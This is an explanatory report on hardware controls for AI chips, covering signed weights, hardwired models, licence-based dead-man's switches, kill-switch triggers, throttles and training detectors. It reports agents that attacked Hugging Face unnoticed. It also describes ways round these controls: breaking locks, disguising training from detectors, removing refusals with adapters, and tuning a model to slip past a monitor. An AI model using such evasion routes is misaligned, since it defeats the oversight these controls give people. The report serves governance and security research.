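*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* does part of this. Its hash covers the base weights and an adapter, and a later signed statement ties the model, the system prompt and the input to the output. That statement is useful evidence of which input led to which output, but it doesn't show that anyone should have submitted the input. Signing can be used to approve anything that exists before the model is deployed, but only to record what arrives later, such as the input.

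### Locks that people have built

The simplest form is a signature attached to the model file, which lets anyone who downloads the file check where it came from. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a proof of concept that uses secure hardware to support such claims about a model's origin. The check protects a user who wants the genuine model from being given a doctored one, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately running a doctored model, because their computer doesn't have to check the signature.

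Confidential inference goes further by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the rest of the computer, including its administrator, cannot read or alter. NVIDIA GPUs need a suitable Intel or AMD processor for this, as Gu and colleagues explain, so the user has to trust two manufacturers. In the *Attestable Audits* design, the environment compares the hash of the model it receives with the hash of the model an auditor tested, and stops if they differ. This is close to the lock in the 16 GB example, except that the provider chooses to run the model in the environment.

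Users of the big commercial models don't yet get this evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that none of them offered attested inference through its model interface, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying protected computing. The paper suggests that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting systems they already run. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tested an open-source model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, against a biology data set inside a protected H100.

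The designs so far let a chip or server check which model it is running. A lock can also make a model usable only on certain chips. Only this second kind of lock hinders someone who steals or downloads a model and runs it on hardware they choose.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and Mithril Security, a start-up, produced an early demonstration. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes an owner who leases a valuable model to a borrower. The borrower runs the model on their own machines but never has direct access to the weights, because the model stays in a protected area of an Intel processor. The owner receives trustworthy usage figures and can switch the model off remotely. The two groups published the code and suggested that the United States might lease models to its allies this way.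 They also said that the system wasn't necessarily ready for use. It ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, which made it slow, and known attacks on the hardware still needed fixes.

Clifford and colleagues tried to get a similar result without any special security hardware. Their "soft locks" exploit the fact that chips differ in the shortcuts they support. One such shortcut is pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero so that a suitable chip can skip them. The researchers fine-tuned models to work at one level of pruning and fail at another, by minimising

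*L*(authorised) + *λ*(*ε* − *L*(unauthorised))².

The first term rewards correct answers at the authorised level. The second pushes the error at the unauthorised level towards a high target *ε*, set to 5. Guessing among 100 categories gives an error of about 4.6. ResNet-50, an image classifier, was locked against 25% pruning and tested on 100 categories. It kept its 78% accuracy at the authorised level but scored about 1% at the unauthorised level, no better than chance.

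The researchers then attacked their own locks by retraining the models. Image models locked against 5% or 25% pruning did not regain the accuracy of an unlocked model. Those locked against 50% pruning recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the data. Retraining BERT, a small language model, took roughly as much work as fine-tuning a pruned model in the first place. The attacker also needs suitable training data.

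However, an attacker may not need to retrain the model. Adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy in some cases, with almost no effort. An attacker can also imitate the authorised chip in software, which made each run of a language model with 2.7 billion weights take about 1.9 times as long. A slowdown of that size might deter a business rival, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants a dangerous model badly enough to steal it.

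"Hard locks" encrypt the weights with a key derived from measurable characteristics of the chip. One version counts how many clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long series of additions. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys. On a small image model, each guess took about 1.3 seconds of processor time, so trying every key would take 16 days on one processor and less than half an hour on a thousand. Each guess would take longer on a larger model, but an attacker could instead rent a GPU of the right type and measure the cycle count. Two of the GPU models tested, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, had the same count.

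A better version uses the random pattern that appears in a chip's memory when the power comes on. The pattern gives more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. In a 2025 poster, Clifford and colleagues note that this version needs firmware support that is currently missing. They also say that none of these locks provides security by itself, and that the locks aren't designed to stop an attacker who has physical access to an authorised chip. Such an attacker could presumably unlock the model, copy the weights and fine-tune them as usual.

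### Models built into the chip

In February 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas presented the HC1, a chip that has no weight file to check because Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is built into its circuit. *Ankhdjet* (2026), which describes an open-source tool for designing such chips, explains that the HC1 holds the weights in mask ROM, the same kind of memory that Petrie would use for a permission key. The weights need far more of it, since eight billion weights at 3 bits each take up 3 GB and a key takes up a few hundred bits.

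Taalas built the chip for speed rather than safety. An ordinary accelerator has to fetch the weights from memory for every token, which takes time and energy. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites the company's own measurements of about 17,000 tokens per second for the HC1. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion. It plans to use the technology alongside its own GPUs but hasn't said in which products or when.

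Several research groups have proposed similar designs. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) would store weights in the three-dimensional layout of the chip's metal wires, and claims that this would reduce the cost of the masks used to manufacture the chip by a factor of 112. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes selling models as cartridges, like those of old games consoles, and estimates that copying the weights out of one would cost 25 times as much as copying them from software. Both figures come from the designers and describe chips that have not been built. The copying estimate also concerns theft, which matters little for a model like Llama that anyone can download.

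Fine-tuning, stolen signing keys and software attacks can't change the weights in an HC1. The chip can't run a different model either, so nobody can repurpose it for something more dangerous. This is the strongest lock on weights in any product so far, and it doesn't depend on a program to check them.

Hardwiring a model's weights into a chip still doesn't lock its behaviour. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that users can adjust how much text the HC1 takes into account and can fine-tune it with LoRA adapters. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an adapter removed refusals from Llama 3.1 8B, the same model the HC1 runs. That result may not carry over to the HC1, because the experiment used ordinary weights rather than the chip's heavily rounded ones, and the chip might not accept as large an adapter. Prompts, retrieved documents and tools can also change a hardwired model's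 behaviour, just as they can any other model's.

The same permanence prevents repairs. Suppose somebody publishes a phrase that reliably gets past the model's refusals. The developer of an ordinary model can train a corrected version and distribute it as a file. A new model for the HC1 requires two new masks, according to *Ankhdjet*, and about two months at the factory, according to the iXBT report. Someone then has to replace every chip, and owners who prefer the old one may keep it. In the meantime, the developer can only work around the fault with an output filter or an adapter.

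An open adapter slot therefore lets the developer send out repairs, but it also lets an attacker send out harmful adapters. Removing the slot prevents both. The obvious compromise is to accept only signed adapters, which brings back secure boot, with its keys, version numbers and checking program.

Chip designers mostly see fixed weights as a drawback. *BitROM* (2025), another design that stores weights in ROM, calls them a major limitation because one chip can't serve different tasks, and cites hybrids that add rewritable memory for adapters. *Exstill* (2026) describes single-model chips as "obsolete the moment the model changes". Its chip fixes the model's architecture, the pattern of calculations, but loads the weights from outside. This keeps much of the speed of a single-model chip but doesn't lock the weights.

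### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file, and attestation shows that a particular machine loaded it, but only testing can show how the model behaves.

Protected hardware can tie those tests to a specific model. In *Attestable Audits*, the hardware runs the auditor's tests and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the tests. A user who later sees the same model hash knows that the result applies to the model they are using. *Attestable Audits* gives the example of a score for resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack the model. Without this check, a company could give the auditor a safe model and sell a different one.

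But the result is still only a test score. An auditor who didn't know the secret phrase in Qi and colleagues' altered model might well have passed the model. The developer would then have signed its hash, and every chip with the lock would have accepted the model.

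## How would a shutdown built into the chip work?

A chip with a built-in switch could run until it receives an "off" message, or it could shut down when it stops receiving "on" messages. Only the second kind, a dead-man's switch, can stop a chip that nobody can reach. Engineers have designed both kinds, and a throttle that slows a chip instead of stopping it.

### Sending "off" or withholding "on"

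Suppose a thief moves 1,000 accelerators to a building with metal walls and no internet connection. An "off" message from the authority that controls the switch can't reach the chips, so they keep running. But if the chips need fresh permission every day, the isolation makes them stop, because permission can't reach them either. The authority only has to stop signing permissions for the chips, and it can do that without knowing where they are.

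A dead-man's switch would stop legitimate work as well as theft if a cable broke or the authority failed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection, and emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or couriers with storage devices. He also warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

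Longer licences make an outage less harmful, but they also delay an intended shutdown. A chip that received a week's permission this morning can keep running for up to a week after the authority decides to shut it down. An "off" message can take effect within microseconds if it arrives. A chip could have both, so that a message could stop it quickly at a cooperative data centre and the licence would limit how long it kept working if it were lost.

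The dead-man's switch is an established idea in small connected devices. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a timer that resets a device unless a trusted hub keeps postponing the reset. To postpone it, the device sends the hub a random number, and the hub returns a signed "deferral ticket" for that number. If malicious software blocks the exchange, the timer runs out and the device restarts. *GAROTA* (2021) mentions earlier timers of this kind that needed a separate microprocessor or the protected part of an ARM processor. These devices restart so that their owner can repair them, whereas an AI chip with a dead-man's switch would stay unusable until someone authorised it again.

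### One licence cycle

Petrie would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each accelerator. Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is 0, so the part of the chip that it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonce to the authorising body, probably through the chip's owner.
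3. If the body approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its mask ROM. The licence must match the nonce that the block sent out.
5. If the check succeeds, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, and its part of the chip starts working.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At 0, the block halts its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

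In symbols, let *A* be the allowance, *N* the nonce, *s* the signature, *K* the public key and *a* the amount that one licence adds. Then

*A* becomes *A* + *a* if Verify(*K*, *N*, *s*) = 1,

*A* becomes *A* − 1 after each operation,

and the gate *g* is 1 while *A* is above 0.

For example, suppose a block performs one operation per clock cycle on a chip running at 1,410 MHz, or 1.41 billion cycles per second. A licence for one day of continuous work must add about 122 trillion operations to the allowance (1.41 billion × 86,400 seconds). If no other licence arrives, the block stops after 24 hours of continuous work, or after two days if the chip is idle half the time. The authority therefore knows how much work the chip can still do but not exactly when it will stop.

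The nonce prevents the owner from recording one licence and reusing it every day, because yesterday's licence is signed for yesterday's nonce. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion nonces. With 128-bit nonces, Petrie puts the chance of a new one matching any of those at about 1 in 10²⁵. Restarting the chip doesn't help an attacker either, because it resets the allowance to 0. An honest owner who restarts a chip also loses any remaining allowance.

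The parts of the chip that carry these messages don't have to be trustworthy. Faulty or hostile software could lose a licence, which would stop the chip, but it couldn't forge one. The messages may worry the owner of an isolated data centre, since someone could hide stolen data in the outgoing nonces, which are supposed to look random. Petrie estimates that these nonces total about 10 kilobytes per chip. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

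*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes licensing as two loops. People decide in a slow online loop how much work a chip may do, and the chip enforces that limit in a fast local loop that needs no network. This separation makes the dead-man's switch practical because nobody has to approve individual calculations, but it also means the chip can't react to anything that happens between licences.

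### Why use thousands of blocks?

Each block controls a small part that the chip needs for its ordinary work, such as a switch that sends data left when the first bit of an address is 0 and right when it is 1. Once enough of these switches stop working, the chip's results are useless.

Petrie estimates the size of a block from published circuits. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator and the switch bring the total to roughly 40,000. For 10,000 blocks,

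40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

The large number of blocks reverses the usual advantage of the attacker. A company that defends a computer network has to protect every entrance, while an intruder needs only one that is open. To unlock Petrie's chip, an attacker has to get past thousands of separate blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Suppose an attack works on any one block 99.9% of the time, and a single failure ruins the chip. The chance of succeeding on all 10,000 blocks is

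0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000.

This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A mistake in a circuit they all share, a weakness in the signature method, or a stolen signing key could open all of them at once. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on one chip, so that breaking the signature method would not open every block. One design uses no cryptography. Each block of this type holds 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and the nonce selects 50 of them for the licence to reveal. Petrie estimates that an attacker who had seen five years of monthly licences would still need about a year of guessing, provided the block makes each attempt take a second.

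Each added block also makes it more likely that a chip will contain a fault. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stopped it, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and would rely on the methods that chip designers already use for other repeated circuits. He also expects that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, even though they take up little space.

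*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a secure block. Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to keep power measurements from revealing secrets and to detect deliberate glitches, and Petrie's estimate leaves little room for it. Even so, blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5% of the chip.

The same survey compares the blocks with FlexHEG, a design by Petrie and other colleagues that puts enforcement in a single "guarantee processor". This processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors everything that goes in or out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip.

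### A version in firmware

Building new circuits takes years, so Petrie first proposed a licence check that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through an update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles. The example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days at 1,410 MHz.

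In this version, the chip records the number of the last licence it used and accepts only higher ones, instead of using a nonce. Petrie suggests keeping that record in spare one-time fuses, so that nobody can reset it and reuse a licence. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip that has to last five years can use a new licence only about every 18 days. For chips with no suitable memory, he proposes that the chip send a fresh random request to the regulator, much as in his later hardware design.

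Owners could also save up licences and keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. He thought the task was probably simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware wouldn't have to tell one kind of work from another. Based on NVIDIA's public documents, he thought the H100 already had the necessary security features, though perhaps not enough spare fuses. NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switch, which indicates that it hasn't adopted the idea.

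The firmware version is weaker than the later version because the check happens in one place. An attacker who tampers with the usage meter or finds a bug in one signed release may be able to bypass the check. Petrie accepted that physical attacks would work on some chips but thought they would be hard to repeat on thousands.

### An "off" message that software can't forge

Forzani's Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), describes a design in which a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte trigger, and a small module on the chip then disables or slows the computing. How the monitor decides to send the trigger is a separate problem.

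The trigger has to reach the module without giving software a way to control the module. Forzani's module has no address that a program can write to. It monitors the data that the chip writes out to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can see, and looks for a valid trigger. Any 64 bytes could appear in that data, so the module checks each candidate with a secret key stored on the chip. It also keeps a counter so that it can reject old triggers. Otherwise, someone could record a message that had switched the chip back on and replay it after the next shutdown.

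The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about one microsecond at 1,410 MHz. The module would occupy less than one millionth of the area of a GPU. Forzani tested it in chip-design code for two small GPU platforms, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones and switched the computing on and off as intended. Such tests show that the logic is right, but not how a manufactured chip behaves when an attacker has physical access to it.

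Petrie's main design avoids storing a secret key on the chip. Anyone who extracted such a key could forge triggers for that chip and for every other chip that shared the key.

An "off" message is also useless if someone blocks it. Forzani tried to make the trigger hard to filter out by disguising it as ordinary sentences. The numbers a language model uses to represent their meaning would carry the hidden bytes. The cryptography worked, but his own analysis found that the sentences were unusual enough for a program to detect, and that the decoding looked different from ordinary use of a model. Even a better disguise wouldn't help with a disconnected chip, since no text from outside reaches it.

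### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani propose reducing a chip's performance by degrees instead of shutting it down fully. An operator could do this while still unsure whether a threat is real. Their throttle restricts access to two kinds of fast memory. The L2 cache holds recently used data for the whole chip, and each core has its own smaller "shared memory".

A language model uses these memories differently at different times. While it reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together and uses the same data repeatedly. While it writes an answer, the chip produces one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive. Ma and Forzani simulated the main calculations for each phase on a model of NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. They cut each resource to one-eighth, or made the delay eight times as long:

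| Control | What it changes | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | New data can use 2 of 16 storage places | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| L2 cache delay | Each request waits longer | 3% | 80% | No cycle count |
| L2 cache bandwidth | The cache replies less often | 66% | 19% | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Shared memory access | 4 memory banks work at once instead of 32 | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

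No single control slows both reading and writing much, so an operator would need at least two. A smaller cache slows reading because the chip has to fetch the same data from main memory repeatedly, but it hardly affects writing, which reuses little data. Extra delay mainly slows writing, because the chip has little else to do while it waits, whereas during reading it can do other useful work.

The controls act quickly. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 5,000 cycles take 3.5 microseconds and 80,000 take 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani give the second figure as about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake. Shrinking the cache takes longest because data already in the closed-off places stays usable until newer data replaces it. Ma and Forzani give no settling time for the added delay because most of its effect appears as a long tail at the end of the calculation.

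An 80% cut would slow a model that normally writes 50 tokens a second to 10, so a 400-token answer would take 40 seconds instead of eight. The delay could give people time to intervene in a cyberattack that needs millions of tokens, but it would do little to stop a model from writing a short set of dangerous instructions. Ma and Forzani note that an AI system could respond by switching to a smaller, faster model, and they count that as a success because the smaller model would be less capable.

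If two controls each halve a chip's speed and their effects multiply, a quarter of the speed remains with both in use. Most of the pairs that Ma and Forzani tested slowed the chip less than multiplying their separate effects would predict, because the chip was already waiting on one bottleneck when they added the other. A few pairs slowed it more than predicted. For example, a chip with a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect.

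Ma and Forzani also tested the throttle on six programs from NVIDIA's sample collection, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. The same was mostly true of the shared-memory control, but it did slow FDTD3d, a physics simulation that relies on the same memory. Turning off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. The test was small, with only six programs at their default settings, and the throttle can't separate one language model from another.

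Each control adds at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, which is negligible for a GPU. Most of the circuits resemble ones that chip designers already use to share a cache between programs or limit traffic. Malek (2026) first designed the shared-memory control in a student project, *The AI Kill Switch*, and tested it in chip-design code. All the performance figures come from simulation. Ma and Forzani used a real A100 only to check which parts of the chip the language-model calculations rely on.

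Ma and Forzani call the throttle impossible to bypass, but this depends on their assumption that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, and they didn't test the throttle by attacking it. A model with full control of the host computer could rewrite its programs to suit slower memory. Ma and Forzani plausibly argue that such software changes would gain it little, because the programs they tested already adapt themselves well.

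The throttle also needs something to set its level. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. The detector would depend on progress in reading a model's intentions from its internal activity, and someone could block the command. A licence could avoid the problem of blocked commands by making slow operation the default. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A calculation that normally takes a day would then take 100 days, but the owner could still use the chip for simple tasks and request another licence.

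### A working gate for single jobs

A licence can also cover a single job instead of a day's use of a chip. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that requires separate approval for each job an accelerator performs. The gate runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, rather than in simulation.

Normally, software starts a job by writing settings into the accelerator. These give the locations of the input, the weights and the output, and the size of the calculation. Writing the last setting starts the accelerator, which runs with whatever values were written. In El-Hadedy's system, a separate board chooses the settings, encrypts them and adds a sequence number and an authentication tag. The software can deliver this package, but it can't write to the accelerator directly. The gate checks the whole package and confirms that its number is higher than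 any it has accepted before. It records the new number before starting the job.

El-Hadedy ran a small language model on the board 100 times. Each run took 210 jobs, and the gate released all 21,000. It released none of the 14,700 packages that he altered or sent a second time. He also proved mathematically that, for any input, the gate never starts writing to the accelerator unless the cipher circuit has reported a valid tag.

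El-Hadedy used a software model to compare checking a job's settings one at a time with checking them all together. Each test job combined the first settings of one approved job with the remaining settings of another. When the model checked each setting separately, 8,000 of the 11,000 mixed jobs started running with a combination of settings that nobody had approved. When it checked all the settings together, none did.

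The gate adds about ten microseconds to the start of each job, a small delay given that jobs typically took between 0.7 and 2.1 milliseconds. However, El-Hadedy didn't measure how long the separate board needed to prepare and deliver each approval. A single pass through this small model needs 210 approvals, and anything larger would need a fast connection to the authority. Petrie's licences avoid that traffic because each one covers a large amount of work.

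The gate fixes where the accelerator reads an approved job's data, but the software can still put different data there, including a different prompt or altered weights. The gate also relies on trusted control of its key, its reset and the circuits loaded onto the FPGA. Anyone who could reset it and load another key could approve their own jobs. El-Hadedy's design does not address physical attacks.

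### How close are these designs to products?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Its April 2026 rating puts hardware off-switches on the third step, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. El-Hadedy's gate, published in November, is a working prototype of part of the idea, but it guards a small accelerator on a board that draws about 5 watts. Petrie's security blocks exist only as a design on paper. Forzani's switch exists as tested chip-design code, and the throttle's performance figures come from a simulator.

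Some of the necessary parts are already in commercial chips. The H100 has secure boot, attestation, and counters for calculations, memory accesses and power use. The counters could serve as a usage meter, but their designers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them, so they would be a weak defence against a determined owner. Some chip firms also license individual features, as Intel does with Intel On Demand. No data-centre accelerator yet combines these parts and halts when its licence runs out.

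The survey cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in shutdown mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work started at the beginning of 2027, they would be widespread enough some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The survey warns that a mandate may not stay practical, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

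Older chips would remain in use during the transition. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects a significant fraction of the world's computing power to stay outside any hardware controls at first, and that fraction to fall as new chips arrive. It could fall quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would provide only about 4% of the total after four years. But the total would have grown 28-fold, so that 4% would equal all the computing power that existed at the start, and its owners could still run any model they can run today.

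Only a firmware update could add a licence check to the chips already in use. Where a government can't require the update, Petrie suggests making it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

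## How would anyone know when to use the switch?

A shutdown circuit only carries out a decision that someone or something else has to make. A chip can count its operations and identify the files it has loaded, but these measurements seldom show whether the work is harmful. A second AI model could watch the first for bad behaviour, but then the shutdown would depend on training again. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI controlled the machines throughout, but it did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it had ended.

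The throttle that Ma and Forzani designed would work with any detector whose signal reaches the chip by a route as well protected as the throttle itself. Engineers can therefore build the throttle before anyone has a good detector, but they will still need one. A dead-man's switch has the same problem, since the authority has to decide whose licences to renew. If it renews all of them automatically, the switch will stop only chips that have gone missing.

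### What a chip can measure

A chip can record a few things fairly directly:

- The amount of work. The H100's built-in counters cover traffic to other chips and to the host computer as well as calculations, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add the number of accelerators that work together and the pattern of their communication.
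- Time. Any chip can count its own clock cycles, but a rule about dates needs a protected clock that the owner can't reset.
- Location, within limits. A chip can sign a reply to a random challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 km away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using location reports to check that exported chips haven't reached a forbidden buyer.
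- The files it has loaded, which it can identify by their hashes.

Measurements of a chip's activity don't reveal a user's purpose. If two customers use the same model to search a million lines of code for security flaws, one to repair them and the other to exploit them, the chip does nearly the same calculations for both. The difference appears only later, on other computers. Honesty is no easier to measure, because a 200-token answer takes about the same number of operations whether it is true or false.

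### Telling training from ordinary use

Researchers have had more success with the cruder question of whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that many proposed regulations depend on this distinction. One proposed treaty, for example, would restrict large training runs but let people use finished models.

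In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software sorted the samples into training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power during the step that updates the weights. They used an outside probe because the operator's software reads the chip's built-in counters, so a dishonest operator could invent the readings or replay old ones.

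Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. When they prepared the detector with three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, it usually caught at least 99% of the training. The exception was a disguise that mixed small LoRA updates with ordinary answers, where it caught 48% to 88%. Adding a rule for detecting the power dip raised this to at least 98%, though they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

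A power meter for a whole site might also detect training. When many chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the site's power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of a data centre, that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm and that hiding it would be expensive.

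Meters like these could help enforce a limit on training. They would be of little use against someone who asks a trained model for a weapon recipe, because harmful and harmless requests produce the same kind of power trace.

### The flexHEG proposal

FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", would check more detailed rules. Its guarantee processor could read, block or encrypt the data and instructions that pass into or out of the accelerator. The accelerator could carry out only the instructions that this processor permitted. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how it could limit the size of a training run:

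1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that went into an intermediate result and records the total in a signed "receipt".
2. The result travels to the next chip with its receipt.
3. Before that chip combines several results, its guarantee processor adds up their receipts and the cost of the new operation.
4. If the total exceeds the limit, the processor blocks the operation.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Three groups of chips have each done 4 × 10²⁴ operations on separate parts of a model. Combining their work would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the chips would block it.

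The receipts are useful only if the accelerator did the work the software declared. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. If a developer misreports 500 calculations and the processor repeats one in 100, the chance that it misses all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

Petrie and colleagues list other rules that are precise enough for a program to check. The numbers in this table are examples:

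| Rule | What the processor checks | What the rule doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A training run may use at most 10²⁵ operations | The sum of the receipts | Whether a smaller model is dangerous |
| At most 1,000 chips may work together | Which chips exchange data at high speed | Whether several clusters serve one project |
| A large job needs a current licence | The signature and expiry date | What the licence holder wants the job for |
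| A model must pass a named test before use | A signed receipt for the test | Whether the test covers the right dangers |
| Weights may leave the chip only in encrypted form | Which chips can decrypt them | What an approved recipient does with the model |

Each rule concerns a quantity, a signature or a list. "Do not help a criminal" can't take that form, because whether someone is a criminal depends on facts outside the data centre.

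Developers could also get around the precise rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a system made of several networks, with little communication between them, could stay under a limit on the size of each one. A developer might also disguise the results of earlier computing as training data. The researchers propose inspecting the data and updating the rules as people discover new ways around them.

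Another limit is Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly whether it will behave in a given way. Petrie and Aarne aren't sure how much this matters for AI chips. The guarantee processor could avoid the problem by checking operations as they happen, but then it might detect a violation only after much of the work is done.

FlexHEG is still a proposal. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, without the full security the design requires.

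### When the monitor is another AI model

A monitor has to read what the model writes and does to catch harmful behaviour that no counter can measure. People can do this for a few conversations but not for millions, so the usual proposal is to use another AI model. Petrie and Aarne suggest a language model that runs locally and searches usage logs for disguised work. Petrie and colleagues note that the checking program in an ambitious version of flexHEG might be a large AI model.

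In the notation used earlier, *x* is the request, *y* is the answer and *g* is the gate. Let *v* be the monitor's weights, *M* its estimate of the danger and *t* the level that triggers a shutdown. Then

*g* = 0 if *M*(*x*, *y*; *v*) > *t*, and 1 otherwise.

Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change *v*, and a signature check can ensure that the chip runs the approved monitor. This is an advantage over a refusal stored in the main model's weights. But *v* also comes from training on examples, so the monitor may miss a danger unlike those examples, and an attacker may find wording that it misclassifies. Read-only code at the start of the chain can establish which monitor is running, but the monitor's accuracy still depends on training, which the hardware was supposed to replace.

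The main model's weights affect *g* again because they determine *y*. The simple gate did not depend on the model's output, so gradient descent could not loosen it. With a monitor, someone can fine-tune the main model to write harmful answers that score below *t*.

Simpler detectors have a similar weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp's software also learned from labelled examples. They report that the most effective disguise against Rahman and Tajdari's detector reduced its detection rate to 42.6%. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who doesn't fear discovery could keep altering a forbidden job until the detector failed to flag it. Keeping the detector secret would make this harder, but some international agreements would require every party to inspect it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest searching old logs again with improved detectors, which might deter someone who fears later punishment but would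 come too late to stop the job.

### Why most alarms could be false

Real incidents may be so rare that even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one session in a million is a real incident, and the monitor detects 99% of real incidents but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless sessions. In 100 million sessions, it would detect 99 of the 100 real incidents and raise about 100,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 for each true one.

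In symbols, let *p* be the share of sessions that are real incidents, *d* the detection rate and *r* the false-alarm rate. The probability *P* that an alarm is real is

*P* = *dp* / (*dp* + *r*(1 − *p*)),

which is about 0.1% here. Detecting every incident would add only one true alarm to the 99. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

A second monitor of the same quality could help much more. If the system acted only when both raised an alarm, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about 100 false alarms and 98 true ones. But two monitors trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

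False alarms are more disruptive when the switch stops a whole chip. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 and the chip serves 100 harmless sessions at once, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Automatic shutdown would then interrupt all 100 sessions nearly one time in ten.

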